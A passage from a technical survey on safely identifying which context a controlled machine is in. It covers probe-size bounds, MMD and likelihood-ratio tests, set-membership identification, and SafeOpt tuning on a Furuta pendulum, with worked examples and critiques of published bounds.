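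These conditions may be stricter than the designer needs, because they cover even the parameters that are already known. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) defines excitation relative to a set of candidate systems and shows that an input has to excite only the uncertain parts; otherwise, some wrong candidate produces the same trajectory as the true system. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) likewise finds that, with suitable prior knowledge, some inputs outperform persistently exciting ones. This helps when there are only a few possible contexts, since the probe then only has to make each pair respond differently. But the 2026 paper leaves experiments with constraints on the system's trajectory to future work, so the designer still has to check that an efficient input is safe.

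### How strong the probe may be

The stricter test of Furieri and colleagues, a corollary of their robust design method, requires a controller that tolerates disturbances up to w_∞ + η_∞, the bound on the existing disturbance plus the bound on the probe. If no controller K passes, the designer can try a smaller η_∞. If one does, the system runs with

u = K·y + η + w

where y contains the noisy measurements, w is the disturbance, and η is any signal that stays within η_∞. The search can change the safe policy as well as the probe, because a controller that copes with ordinary disturbances may not cope with the larger ones.

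When the safe policy already exists and the closed loop is linear, the largest permitted probe follows from a short formula. Suppose that a quantity must not exceed L in size and that the system starts at rest. Let h_c(j) be the value of that quantity j steps after a single pulse of size 1 at the input, in context c. In the worst case, every disturbance and every value of the probe pushes in the harmful direction, and the effects add up to (w_∞ + η_∞) times the sum of |h_c(j)| over all j. The system is therefore safe if

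η_∞ ≤ L / H − w_∞

where H is the largest of these sums over all the contexts still possible. This bound also covers resonance, because the worst case includes a probe that happens to oscillate at the most harmful frequency. If the policy damps the system poorly in even one context, its pulses die away slowly, H is large, and little or no room remains for a probe.

### A worked example

Take an invented system with one state variable:

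x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The context a is either 0.9 or 1.1, and x must stay between −1 and 1. The noise w has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the safety calculation treats it as never exceeding 0.2. (Gaussian noise would exceed 0.2 in size about once in 16,000 steps, so this is an idealisation.) The safe policy is u = −x. With a probe, the state follows

x(k+1) = (a − 1)·x(k) + η(k) + w(k)

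The factor a − 1 is −0.1 or 0.1, so the effect of a pulse shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step, and H = 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/(1 − 0.1). The probe may reach 0.7, because (0.2 + 0.7)/(1 − 0.1) = 1.

For the evidence, compare what the two contexts predict. Both predict that the probe moves the next state by η, so this immediate effect says nothing about a. The predictions differ only by 0.2·x(k), which gives an expected evidence of

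(0.2·x)² / (2 × 0.05²) = 8x² nats per step.

The probe helps one step later, by moving x away from zero. On average, x² equals the sum of the probe's power and the noise variance, divided by 1 − 0.1². The table shows how long various probes take to collect 6.9 nats, which corresponds to an error probability of one in a thousand.

| Probe | Largest possible size of x | Nats per step | Steps for 6.9 nats |
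|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.02 | about 340 |
| Random sign, ±0.1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 68 |
| Random sign, ±0.35 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.175, cut off at ±0.7 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 26 |
| Uniform between −0.7 and 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Random sign, ±0.7 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 2 |

A system that starts at zero needs one extra step, because the first probe only moves the state away from zero. The strongest probe still needs only three steps, compared with about 340 for the noise alone. The last three probes use up the same safety margin, and the binary signal is by far the fastest of them because it has the lowest peak factor. When the probe stops, x returns to within 0.3 of zero after one step.

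The noise alone identifies the context in this example, though it never would in the first section's. Here the effect of the input is known, so a is the only unknown. For the same reason, a constant probe of 0.7 would also work. It would hold the state near 0.64 if a is 0.9 and near 0.78 if a is 1.1. I would still prefer a probe that changes sign, because a constant actuator error of about 0.16 would make a = 0.9 look exactly like a = 1.1 under the constant probe.

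The bound of 0.7 depends on the designer's assumptions. If the true value of a were 1.3, which is not on the list, the same probe could drive the state to 1.29. If the motor can't deliver more than 1.2 in either direction, the policy and the probe together must stay within that range, which lowers the largest allowable probe to 0.46.

The bound on the probe rises as the uncertainty about a falls. Suppose that a could lie anywhere between 1 − r and 1 + r. The largest safe probe is then 0.8 − r. With r = 0.5 it is 0.3, and if the data from that probe narrow the range to r = 0.1, the next probe can be 0.7, which has more than five times the power. With r = 0.8, no probe is safe, and the designer would have to start by learning what they can from the system's response to noise.

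### Whether random noise is enough

The policy u = −x is linear, but many safe policies aren't. For example, robust model predictive control plans several steps ahead, applies the first command and then plans again. Its commands usually depend nonlinearly on the state. A policy may also change over time as the target moves. It is not obvious that random noise still reveals the dynamics when it passes through such a policy.

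Li and colleagues prove that it does if the system itself is linear. They allow any policy, including one that depends on the whole history, provided that the state and input stay bounded. The process noise and the probe must each be bounded, average zero, be independent from step to step and vary in every direction. The error of the least-squares estimate (the model that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors) is then at most of the order of

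B·√(n + m) / (σ_η·√T)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise distributions. Here n and m are the numbers of state variables and inputs, B bounds the size of the state and input together, σ_η measures the strength of the probe and T is the number of steps. For a weak probe, halving the error takes four times as many steps or a probe twice as strong. The rate is the same as for linear policies.

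The proof shows that every weighted combination of the state variables and inputs keeps varying, however complicated the policy is, so the data are eventually enough to identify every parameter. If nearly all the weight is on the state, the process noise keeps the combination varying, and the bounded inputs carry too little weight to cancel the noise. If the inputs carry more weight, the probe keeps the combination varying, because the policy chooses its command independently of the probe value that the controller then adds.

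Li and colleagues also tried this in simulation, on a system with a = 1.2 and b = 0.9. They gave the controller only a range for each parameter, 1 to 1.2 for a and 0.9 to 1.1 for b. The controller kept its predictions inside a tube, a band around the planned path that covers all possible deviations. Li and colleagues widened this tube to make room for a binary probe. The state and input stayed within their limits of ±10, and the estimates improved with longer runs and generally with stronger probes. When the probe was too strong, the planner found no safe plan. The errors were smaller when the controller had to follow a moving target, since this task also provided some excitation.

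The theorem doesn't carry over to all nonlinear systems. Li and colleagues contrast it with a 2022 result by Mania and colleagues on systems in which the unknown parameters multiply known nonlinear functions of the state and the probe. Independent random noise is not enough to learn these systems efficiently, so the controller has to plan its excitation. For example, gentle random steering may never make a car's tyres slip enough to reveal the peak of the friction curve. The controller has to take the car to a more informative state, and the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) lists finding such states and reaching them safely as a challenge.

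### Starting from one safe action

*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer has only a single safe action, not even a feedback policy. This action is a constant command that keeps the system within its limits if the controller repeats it. The application was cooling Google's data centres, where running the fans and the water flow at very high settings keeps the air cool enough but is expensive.

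The dynamics are linear and stable with Gaussian noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The method surrounds the safe action with a ball, meaning all the actions within a distance δ of it, and enlarges the ball as the model improves:

1. Choose random actions inside the ball and record the responses.
2. Estimate A and B by least squares, and compute a radius ε such that the true model lies within ε of the estimate with high probability.
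3. For a proposed δ, search for the worst case, which is the model within ε and the sequence of actions within δ that together push the state furthest over its limit.
4. If the search finds no violation, double δ and search again. If it finds one, try values in between to locate the largest acceptable δ.

The radius ε is proportional to σ/√(n·λ_min), where σ is the noise level, n is the number of recorded steps and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged data matrix, the same eigenvalue as in the finite excitation condition. Poor excitation lowers λ_min, which increases ε and shrinks the ball known to be safe. If the controller always repeated the safe action, λ_min would be zero and ε infinite. The algorithm therefore needs a small ball that the designer already knows to be safe. In the experiments, the search started from a radius of 0.1.

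Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fan coil, a unit that cools air with a fan and cold water. Their model, modified from one of a Google data centre, had five state variables, two inputs (fan speed and water flow) and time steps of 30 seconds. The limit applied to one state variable over runs of 20 steps. In the first experiment they centred the search on the true model and varied ε. The safe ball shrank as ε grew. Its radius was 0.24 at an error of 2.15% of the size of the true parameters, and at larger errors it contained only the safe action. The method therefore allows exploration beyond the ball it is given only if the model is fairly accurate.

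In the second experiment, the algorithm updated the model every 2,000 steps. It used either one ball or up to 14, adding each new ball around an action on the surface of an existing one. The results after 20,000 steps were as follows:

| | Guaranteed error ε | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

Exploring from several balls gave more varied data, which produced a better model from the same number of steps. In both cases the guaranteed error was at least four times the actual error, so the algorithm explored more cautiously than it had to. The 20,000 steps would take almost seven days on a real fan coil, but a data centre has many fan coils and could explore with several at once.

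In these experiments, safety was checked only in expectation, meaning that the average state stays within the limit. If the average sits exactly at the limit, noise pushes the state over it about half the time. The search for the worst case can also miss it. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, point out that the search relies on nonconvex optimisation, which is not guaranteed to find the optimum. For a hard limit, the designer would need extra margin or a method that can prove that no violation exists.

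### When safe learning is impossible

Ahmadi and colleagues provide such a proof for a simpler problem. Their system has no input to probe, though it may be a machine running under a fixed feedback policy. The experimenter instead chooses the state from which each run starts. This serves much the same purpose as a probe, because it moves the system to where the candidate models disagree. A starting state is safe if the system stays within its limits for T steps under every model that is still possible. Each run rules out some models, so the set of safe starting states can only grow, as the permitted probe did in the worked example.

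For a linear system with n state variables and no noise, their algorithm for one-step runs (T = 1) either finds the exact dynamics in at most n runs or proves that no safe sequence of runs can find them. It uses the fact that, in a linear system, a start that is a weighted sum of earlier starts leads to the same weighted sum of their outcomes, so a run from it would add no information. If every safe start is such a sum and more than one model still fits the data, the dynamics can't be learned safely. Longer runs can't help, since a start that is safe for many steps must also be safe for one.

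One of their examples shows how narrow the way in can be. Two variables evolve as

x₁(k+1) = p·x₁(k) + q·x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = r·x₁(k) + s·x₂(k)

and both must stay between 1 and 3. The experimenter knows that p and s lie between 1 and 2, and q and r between 0 and 1. At first, the only safe start is (1, 1), because any other could take a variable above 3. Suppose that the system moves from there to (1, 2). Then p + q = 1, which is possible only if p = 1 and q = 0, and r + s = 2. The start (2, 1) is now safe, because it leads to a first value of 2 and a second value of 2 + r, which is at most 3. If the second value turns out to be 3, r and s must both be 1, and the experimenter knows the whole system after two runs. An experimenter who had to fix all the starts in advance could use only (1, 1) and would never learn r and s.

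If the upper limit were 2.9 instead of 3, even (1, 1) could lead to a violation. No first run would be safe, so learning would be impossible, even though the uncertainty about the system would be the same. This happens because the limits exclude the state of rest at (0, 0). When the limits leave some room on every side of rest and the unknown parameters are bounded, a small enough displacement is always safe for one step, and in a system without noise it reveals as much as a large one.

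Longer safe runs reduce the number of starts needed. With T = 2, about n/2 runs are enough for almost all systems if the initial safe starts fill a region of full dimension. If every candidate system is stable, one run that is safe forever is usually enough. These counts assume exact measurements. With noise, a single run no longer determines any parameter exactly, and it may take a very long time to learn from a small displacement what a large one would show at once.

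## Telling from the data which context is present

After an identification experiment, the controller must work out which context produced the recorded states and inputs. The method depends on what the designer can supply in advance. If the controller has old recordings from each context, it can look for the closest match. If it has equations and a noise distribution for each context, it can calculate how probable the data are under each one. If it has equations with unknown parameters and a firm limit on the disturbances, it can rule out the parameter values that would require larger disturbances to explain the data.

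The designer needs a bound on the probability that the controller identifies the wrong context, because it may then switch to a policy that wrecks the machine. Identifying no context is less serious, because the controller stays with the safe policy and only loses some performance.

### Comparing recordings

Baumann and Schön store a recording from every context met so far and compare each new recording with all of them. Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions that a computer can estimate directly from samples. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores the similarity of two data points. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2γ²)). It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. For a new recording X and a stored recording X_c with r points each,

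MMD²(X, X_c) = (1/r²)·Σ k(X_i, X_j) + (1/r²)·Σ k(X_c,i, X_c,j) − (2/r²)·Σ k(X_i, X_c,j)

where each sum runs over all i and j. In words, this is the average similarity within the new recording, plus the average similarity within the stored one, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both recordings come from the same distribution, the three averages roughly agree and the result is close to zero. If no point in one recording resembles any point in the other, the last term vanishes. The result can never exceed 2 with a kernel that lies between 0 and 1.

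The usual theory of MMD assumes independent points, but successive states of a machine are strongly correlated. A hundred consecutive states may cover only a small part of the machine's range, so two recordings from the same context can look different because they cover different parts of it. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, measured this effect on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. They compared pairs of runs of the same system, using a test designed to report a difference by mistake at most 5% of the time. The test wrongly reported a difference in 2.67% of cases when the points were 20 time units apart, and in 51% when 100 points were taken within 10 time units.

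The remedy is to thin the recording by keeping only every a*-th point. Solowjow and colleagues find the spacing a* from data:

1. Record many independent runs under the same conditions.
2. From each run, take the state at one moment and the state a steps later.
3. Test whether the earlier and later states are still statistically dependent across the runs.
4. Increase a until the test no longer detects any dependence.

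For people walking on a treadmill, the dependence had mostly disappeared after about five footsteps. Thinning cut recordings of roughly 14,000 points to 25 points each, but matching them to the nearest stored recording still identified with 95.7% accuracy whether a brace was restricting the walker's knee. No spacing works for some systems, such as a point that moves round a circle in equal steps, because they never become independent of their past. The procedure detects this because the measured dependence doesn't fall.

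The method also assumes that the recording is stationary, meaning that the distribution of states stays the same throughout. Random noise produces a stationary recording once the machine has settled. Because the machine's response changes as a chirp sweeps through frequencies, the recording isn't strictly stationary, and the theory doesn't fully cover a chirp experiment even if every run uses the same chirp.

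Thinning also discards the order of the states, which may be the only thing that distinguishes two contexts. In the previous section's worked example, x(k+1) = (a − 1)·x(k) + η(k) + w(k), the two contexts differ only in the sign of a − 1, which is −0.1 or 0.1. If the random probe and the noise are both symmetric about zero, the states have the same distribution in both contexts, so MMD applied to single states can't tell them apart, however long the recording. The designer could instead compare pairs of successive states, since x(k) and x(k+1) tend to have the same sign if a is 1.1 and opposite signs if a is 0.9.

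### Why contexts must differ by a minimum amount

A standard two-sample test assumes that two recordings come from the same distribution and rejects that assumption if the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is too large. The designer chooses how often the test may reject a true match. This limits how often the system fails to recognise a known context, which is harmless, but not how often it accepts a false match, which is dangerous.

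No test can limit that mistake without a further assumption. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) gives an example that applies to every test. Suppose the distribution Q picks values at random from a very long list that was itself drawn from a distribution P. P and Q are different, but if the list has a million entries, a sample of 100 values from Q contains a repeat only about 0.5% of the time, and without a repeat it is indistinguishable from a sample from P. Physical contexts pose the same problem, because weights of 100 grams and 100.001 grams produce almost identical recordings.

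Baumann and Schön therefore build a minimum difference into their definition of a context. Two conditions count as different contexts only if the squared MMD between them exceeds a value η_sep in the limit of unlimited data. (The subscript distinguishes it from the probing signal η.) Their Proposition 1 sets

η_sep = 4·√(2K/r)·(1 + √(2·ln(2/δ)))

where K is the largest value of the kernel, r is the number of points after thinning, and δ is the permitted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new recording then comes from context c if, and only if,

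MMD²(X, X_c) < 2·√(2K/r)·(1 + √(2·ln(2/δ′))).

The number δ′ satisfies δ = (δ′ + 2ε)/3, where ε is the assumed probability that two thinned recordings from the same context differ by more than they should. If ε = δ, then δ′ = δ too, and the acceptance threshold is exactly half of η_sep.

For K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following values. The recording times assume 200 samples per second, of which the controller keeps every 50th, the spacing used on the pendulum.

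| Points after thinning | Minimum difference η_sep | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.97 | 12.5 seconds |
| 500 | 0.94 | 2 minutes |
| 2,500 | 0.42 | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 42 minutes |

With 50 points, the guarantee requires the contexts to differ by 2.97 in squared MMD, which can't exceed 2, so it covers no pair of contexts. At 111 points it begins to cover some pairs, but only those whose recordings hardly overlap. The acceptance threshold at 50 points is about 1.49, so a controller that applied it literally would accept almost any stored context. The pendulum experiments identified the weight correctly every time from recordings of 2,500 samples, thinned to 50, but Proposition 1 does not explain that success.

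The threshold in Proposition 1 is much more cautious than it needs to be. It falls in proportion to 1/√r. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* bounds the MMD itself, not its square, so its threshold for squared MMD falls in proportion to 1/r. At 2,500 points, the two thresholds are about 0.21 and 0.01. The earlier paper describes even its own bounds as conservative, because they have to hold for every distribution.

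In practice, a designer can set the threshold by pooling the two recordings, splitting the pool at random many times, and measuring how large the MMD becomes when there is no real difference. This resampling takes a lot of computation. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids it with a modified measure that approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the two sources are the same. These methods detect smaller differences, but they still control only how often they reject a true match. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025), which applies MMD to whole paths, gives examples where the test wrongly treats two processes as one, generally because data are limited.

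The minimum difference compares recordings and does not directly measure safety. With the gain −0.7 and no probe, contexts A and B from the first section would count as a single context, although the gain −1.2 suits A and destabilises B. A designer who merges two conditions because their recordings look alike must check that any policy chosen for one is safe in the other.

### Dropping contexts by likelihood ratio

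If the designer has a probability model for each context, the controller can use the log-likelihood ratio from the first section. It no longer has to thin the data, because each model predicts the next state from the current one and so accounts for the correlation. With more than two contexts, it can drop them one by one. Let p_c be the probability density that context c assigns to the next state, given the current state and the input. Let q be the density that a reference model assigns to the same state. The controller keeps a running total for each context,

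Λ_c = Σ log(q / p_c),

with one term for each step so far. The total measures the evidence against c, and the controller drops c when Λ_c reaches log(1/η_T). As before, η_T is the permitted probability of a violation over the whole run.

The rule rarely drops the true context, because of the property that the first section used for two contexts. If c is the true context, the expected value of each ratio q/p_c is the integral of (q/p_c)·p_c, which is 1, so the product of the ratios always has expected value 1. Let P be the probability that the product ever reaches 1/η_T, and suppose we freeze it when it does. Its expected value is still 1 but is also at least P/η_T, so P can't exceed η_T. This is Ville's inequality. The bound covers the whole run, so the controller can check the totals after each step, change the probe in response, and stop at any time. Repeating a 5% MMD test after every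 step would not keep the overall error rate at 5%, because each repetition adds another chance of error.

The reference model may use earlier data, but not the state it is about to score. A convenient choice is the average of the probabilities that all m contexts assign to the data. With this choice, the controller drops context c when the posterior probability of c, under a uniform prior, falls below η_T/m. At least one context always remains, because the m posterior probabilities add up to 1.

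The guarantee depends on the noise model. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the contexts differ only in the mean they predict, but the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one. Random fluctuations then count too heavily as evidence, and the bound on the probability of dropping the true context rises from η_T to its fourth root, so one in a million becomes about 3 in 100. A designer who isn't sure of the noise level should therefore assume a high value, which slows the elimination but keeps the bound valid.

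### The value of a shorter list

The result can be useful before the controller has narrowed the list to a single context. Saligrama simulated a system of eight components, one of which has a fault. The faulty component moves towards its safety limit by a fixed amount each round, which leaves 36 rounds for diagnosis. Each round, the controller reads one component's sensor. The reading is noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 2.5 if the component is faulty. The controller always reads the sensor it has used least among the components still on the list, and drops a component when the evidence against it reaches 13.8 nats, which corresponds to an error probability of one in a million.

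After the 36 rounds, the controller has to split its countermeasures among all the components still on its list. If n remain, it runs the system at 1/n of full output. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 rounds, where full output earns 1 per round.

| Controller | Components on the list | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, drops nothing | 8 | 0.157 |
| Drops components by likelihood ratio | 3.62 on average | 0.389 |
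| Oracle, knows the fault | 1 | 1 |

The list controller located the fault exactly in only 10.6% of 100,000 trials. In another 88.9% it shortened the list, but not to one component, and this was enough to more than double the robust controller's reward. It never dropped the faulty component, but the safety claim rests on Ville's inequality, not on this count. A reading from a sound component gives 3.125 nats of evidence against a fault there, so the controller needs four or five readings to drop it. It has only 36 readings for eight components, so many sound components are still on the list when time runs out.

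On a machine, ruling out a context may let the controller use a stronger probe and a wider range of states, but the gain depends on which context it rules out. Ruling out the trolley's half-strength motor raises the permitted speed at the stopping point, while ruling out the full-strength motor would not help, because the weaker motor sets the limit. A designer can therefore choose a probe that separates the most restrictive context from the others, even if the others remain hard to tell apart.

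### Shrinking a box of parameters

Quantities such as road friction and air drag can take any value in a range, so a list doesn't suit them. For these parameters, Naveed and colleagues use set-membership identification, which keeps only the values that could have produced the data. The method starts from the previous section's relation between the data and the unknown parameters θ, Y_j = F_j·θ + error, and needs a bound ε on the size of the error. If the disturbance never exceeds w̄ and each measurement covers a time Δ, then ε is Δ·w̄ plus an allowance for numerical error.

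Each update has three steps:

1. For every stored pair, require that no component of Y_j − F_j·θ exceeds ε in size. These requirements are linear inequalities in θ.
2. For each parameter, solve two linear programs, which find the smallest and largest values that satisfy all the inequalities and lie within the previous box.
3. Take these values as the sides of the new box.

The box can only shrink. If the true parameters were in the first box and the error bound holds, every later box contains them with certainty, not just with high probability. The deterministic version of Naveed and colleagues' planner uses the midpoint of the box as its estimate but accepts a policy only if it is safe for every parameter value in the box.

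In the system x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k), suppose that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, its true value is 1.1, and w never exceeds 0.2 in size. A single observation confines a to an interval of width 0.4/|x|. If x = 0.5 and the disturbance is 0.05, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.6, so the controller can discard all values below 0.8. If x = 0.1 with the same disturbance, the interval has a width of 4 and rules out nothing. The true value always stays within the range of remaining values, but without excitation that range stays large.

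A box can also lose information about combinations of parameters. Under the fixed gain −0.7 in the first section, the data determine a − 0.7b but neither a nor b. The possible values of (a, b) form a thin diagonal strip, and a box drawn around the strip contains many pairs that the data have already ruled out. A planner that guards against the whole box is therefore more cautious than necessary. A probe shortens the strip, so a smaller box can contain it.

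The assumed error bound can be too high or too low. Suppose the designer assumes disturbances up to 0.2 but the real ones never exceed 0.1. With |x| = 0.5, the interval for a will then never become narrower than 0.4, however many observations arrive. A bound that is too low is more dangerous. If the assumed bound is still 0.2 but a single disturbance of 0.3 occurs at x = 0.5, the method concludes that a is at least 1.3 and permanently excludes the true value of 1.1. The controller then plans with the wrong range until a later disturbance at the same state pushes the other way by more than 0.1. Only then do the linear programs have no solution, which reveals the error.

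### Prior knowledge and unexpected contexts

The table compares the methods. Its last row uses the earlier example in which a is either 0.9 or 1.1, with a probe that switches at random between −0.7 and 0.7 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | MMD | Likelihood ratio | Set membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | Recordings, a thinning interval and a minimum difference | A probability model for every context | Equations linear in the parameters, a starting box and an error bound |
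| The result is | One matching context, or none | A list of contexts | A box of parameter values |
| Probability of error | At most δ per comparison | At most η_T over the whole run | Zero if the bound holds |
| Steps to tell 0.9 from 1.1 | Impossible from single states | About 3 | About 9 |

The likelihood ratio takes about three steps to reach an error probability of one in a thousand. Set membership identifies the context only when a disturbance rules out the wrong value, which happens in about 12% of steps once the probe has moved the state. Set membership takes longer because it uses only the maximum size of the noise, while the likelihood ratio uses the noise's whole distribution.

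MMD could solve the problem by comparing pairs of successive states, but the problem would still be hard. With a Gaussian probe and any Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between the two sets of pairs is at most 0.0015. For δ = 0.05, Proposition 1 would then require about 200 million pairs after thinning, whereas the likelihood ratio needed 26 steps with a Gaussian probe in the previous section. An MMD test with a less cautious threshold would need far fewer pairs, but it would still rely on recordings for information that the equations already provide.

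MMD has an advantage when the machine meets a context nobody anticipated. If no stored recording matches, the algorithm of Baumann and Schön reports a new context and adds it to the collection. It occasionally adds the same context twice, which wastes some storage and learning time but does no harm. It misses a new context that differs from an old one by less than the minimum difference. A program that always picks the nearest recording, as in the walking experiment, can never report a new context.

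The likelihood ratio compares only the models on the list, so it can strongly favor a wrong model when the true one is missing. If a is really 1.3, evidence for 1.1 over 0.9 accumulates three times as fast at a given state as it would if 1.1 were true, and the controller soon settles on 1.1. Checking the size of the prediction errors would expose the mistake. At x = 0.7, the average squared error of the 1.1 model is almost nine times what the noise should produce. The designer can also add a broad reference model that allows for unlisted values, so that the controller can drop every context on the list. In Saligrama's simulation, where the fault must be in one of the eight components, the controller restores all eight if the list becomes empty. If the list of contexts might be incomplete, the controller should return to the safe policy instead.

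Set membership treats any value inside the starting box as expected, even if no machine has had it before. A value outside the box may go unnoticed for a long time. If a is 1.6 and the box ends at 1.5, an observation at x = 0.5 contradicts the box only when the disturbance exceeds 0.15, which happens about once in 700 steps. The box will usually have shrunk towards its upper edge well before that, which a designer can treat as a warning.

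In all these cases the controller falls back on the safe policy, but the designer showed that policy to be safe only in the contexts thought possible at the start. If the recorded data fit none of them, the controller has reason to stop probing and to bring the machine to a harmless resting state, if it has one.

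## A complete procedure tested on a pendulum with unknown weights

An identification experiment on the Furuta pendulum takes 12.5 seconds and wears the hardware, so Baumann and Schön first photograph the weight, which takes almost no time and causes almost no wear. A classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, estimates which weight is on the pole. They run an identification experiment only if that estimate is too uncertain. Once the controller has a context, a learning algorithm called SafeOpt looks for a better feedback gain for that context.

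### From a photograph to the next run

Let y be the photograph and p_c(y) the true probability of context c given that photograph. Each run then follows these steps:

1. Photograph the weight, convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. For each known context c, compute an estimate p̂_c(y) of the probability and a bound Δ_c(y) on the estimate's error.
3. If the lower bound p̂_c(y) − Δ_c(y) exceeds a threshold p_safe for some context, accept that context and go to step 6.
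4. Otherwise, run the safe policy with a chirp added and record the response.
5. Compare the response with the stored recordings, using the MMD threshold from the previous section. Accept the context that matches, or register a new one if none does. Store the photograph with this label as training data for the classifier.
6. Let SafeOpt choose a gain for the accepted context, run the pendulum with it, and record how well the run went and how close it came to a violation.

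The classifier starts with no training data, so the first runs always include a chirp. Each chirp adds a labelled photograph, which makes later chirps less necessary.

Step 3 uses the lower bound because an estimate from a few photographs can be high but wrong. If the estimate is 0.95 but could be off by 0.4, the lower bound is 0.55. This is below a threshold of 0.8, so the procedure runs the experiment.

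More photographs don't always help. If two sealed boxes look identical but have different weights, and both are equally common, the true probability of each weight is 0.5. No amount of training data will raise the lower bound above 0.5, so the controller has to probe every time.

### How SafeOpt chooses a gain

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, developed the version of SafeOpt that the pendulum uses. It needs at least one gain that is known to be safe, and it needs no equations for the machine. It models the reward and each safety margin with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for every gain a, including gains that nobody has tried. The bounds are μ(a) ± b·σ(a), where b is a multiplier. SafeOpt then repeats three steps:

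1. Certify every gain for which the lower bound on each safety margin is at least zero.
2. Among the certified gains, find those that could turn out to be the best, and those whose results could allow it to certify further gains.
3. Test whichever of these has the widest bounds, and update the model.

In an invented example with one safety margin, the model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the margin at every gain. Its length scale, which sets how far apart two gains can be and still have similar margins, is 0.1. A noiseless test of the starting gain finds a margin of 1. With b = 2 and the type of kernel used for the pendulum's gain (a Matérn kernel), SafeOpt then certifies every gain within 0.032 of the starting one. With a length scale of 0.2, the same test would certify gains up to 0.064 away. A length scale that is too long can therefore lead SafeOpt to certify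 unsafe gains.

SafeOpt also can't cross a range of unsafe gains. If the best gain lies on the other side, SafeOpt will find only the best gain it can reach through certified steps.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that every gain tested in the whole sequence of runs is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, if the multiplier for run n is

b_n = B + 4s·√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here s is the noise level and γ_n measures how much the tests so far could have revealed. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which roughly measures how irregular the function is. The designer has to know B in advance but usually has no good way to find it.

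In practice, engineers tend to set b to a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used b = 2 to tune a quadrotor's controller over 30 flights, none of which was unsafe. They note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk of each run, not of the whole sequence. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut on an artificial function with a norm of 10. With b = 2, SafeOpt violated the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 attempts. The formula would have required a multiplier above 10, because B alone is 10. In the example with the length scale of 0.1, a multiplier of 10 would reduce the certified distance from 0.032 to 0.006, which helps explain why engineers prefer 2.

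SafeOpt's documentation gives 2 as the default multiplier, and Baumann and Schön say they changed only the kernels. Their pendulum runs therefore probably lacked the SafeOpt guarantee on which their safety theorem relies.

SafeOpt can also use results from one context in another. Baumann and Schön use a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 1 for the context. If the three contexts are numbered 1, 2 and 3, this kernel gives a correlation of 0.61 between neighbours and 0.14 between the first and the last. These correlations are reasonable if the contexts are numbered by weight, but if they are numbered in order of discovery, SafeOpt may certify a gain as safe for a heavy weight using results from a light one. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention running SafeOpt separately for each context instead, which avoids this risk but takes more runs.

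### Errors in the classifier

The estimate p̂_c(y) is a weighted sum of earlier labels. A label is 1 if the context was c and 0 otherwise, and photographs that resemble y get more weight. Baumann and Schön need a bound on the error for this particular photograph, since a low average error over all photographs could hide a high one here. Their bound allows for three sources of error:

- The classifier may have seen few photographs like y. This error is at most √Γ·ϱ(y), where Γ limits how irregular p_c can be, and ϱ(y) shrinks as similar photographs accumulate.
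- The labels are all-or-nothing. If p_c(y) is 0.7, each similar photograph contributes a 1 or a 0, so the classifier needs many of them to estimate 0.7, just as it takes many tosses to measure the bias of a coin.
- Some labels are wrong, because the chirp experiment may misidentify the context with probability up to δ_MMD.

To see how much data this takes, suppose all the earlier photographs are identical to y and carry the label c. With the paper's settings, an error probability of 5% and no wrong labels, the lower bound passes 0.8 after 16 photographs. But the true requirement is higher, because the bound for all-or-nothing labels contains a mistake. Baumann and Schön put the constant for the labels' scatter at ¼ or less, but it can't be smaller than the labels' standard deviation, which is ½ when both labels are equally likely. With ½ in the formula, the classifier needs 75 photographs.

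The bound for wrong labels has a more serious problem. It includes the term

(1 − δ_MMD)·S,

where S is either p̂_c(y) or the sum of the estimates for all contexts, depending on how one reads the notation. In both cases S is at least p̂_c(y), provided that no estimate is negative. The lower bound therefore can't exceed

p̂_c(y) − (1 − δ_MMD)·p̂_c(y) = δ_MMD·p̂_c(y).

If 5% of the labels may be wrong, the lower bound is at most 0.05, and no photograph could pass a threshold of 0.8. More reliable labels would reduce that maximum further, which can't be right. The version that Baumann and Schön published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* contains the same term. But their simulated controller accepted some classifications at a threshold of 0.8, so it can't have used the printed formula with a small δ_MMD.

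The likely cause is that the proof uses 1 − δ_MMD where it should use δ_MMD, the upper bound on the probability that a label is wrong. With δ_MMD, the term would be about 0.05 and the classifier would be usable. This correction is plausible but not yet proven, because a complete proof would also have to handle labels that receive negative weights.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

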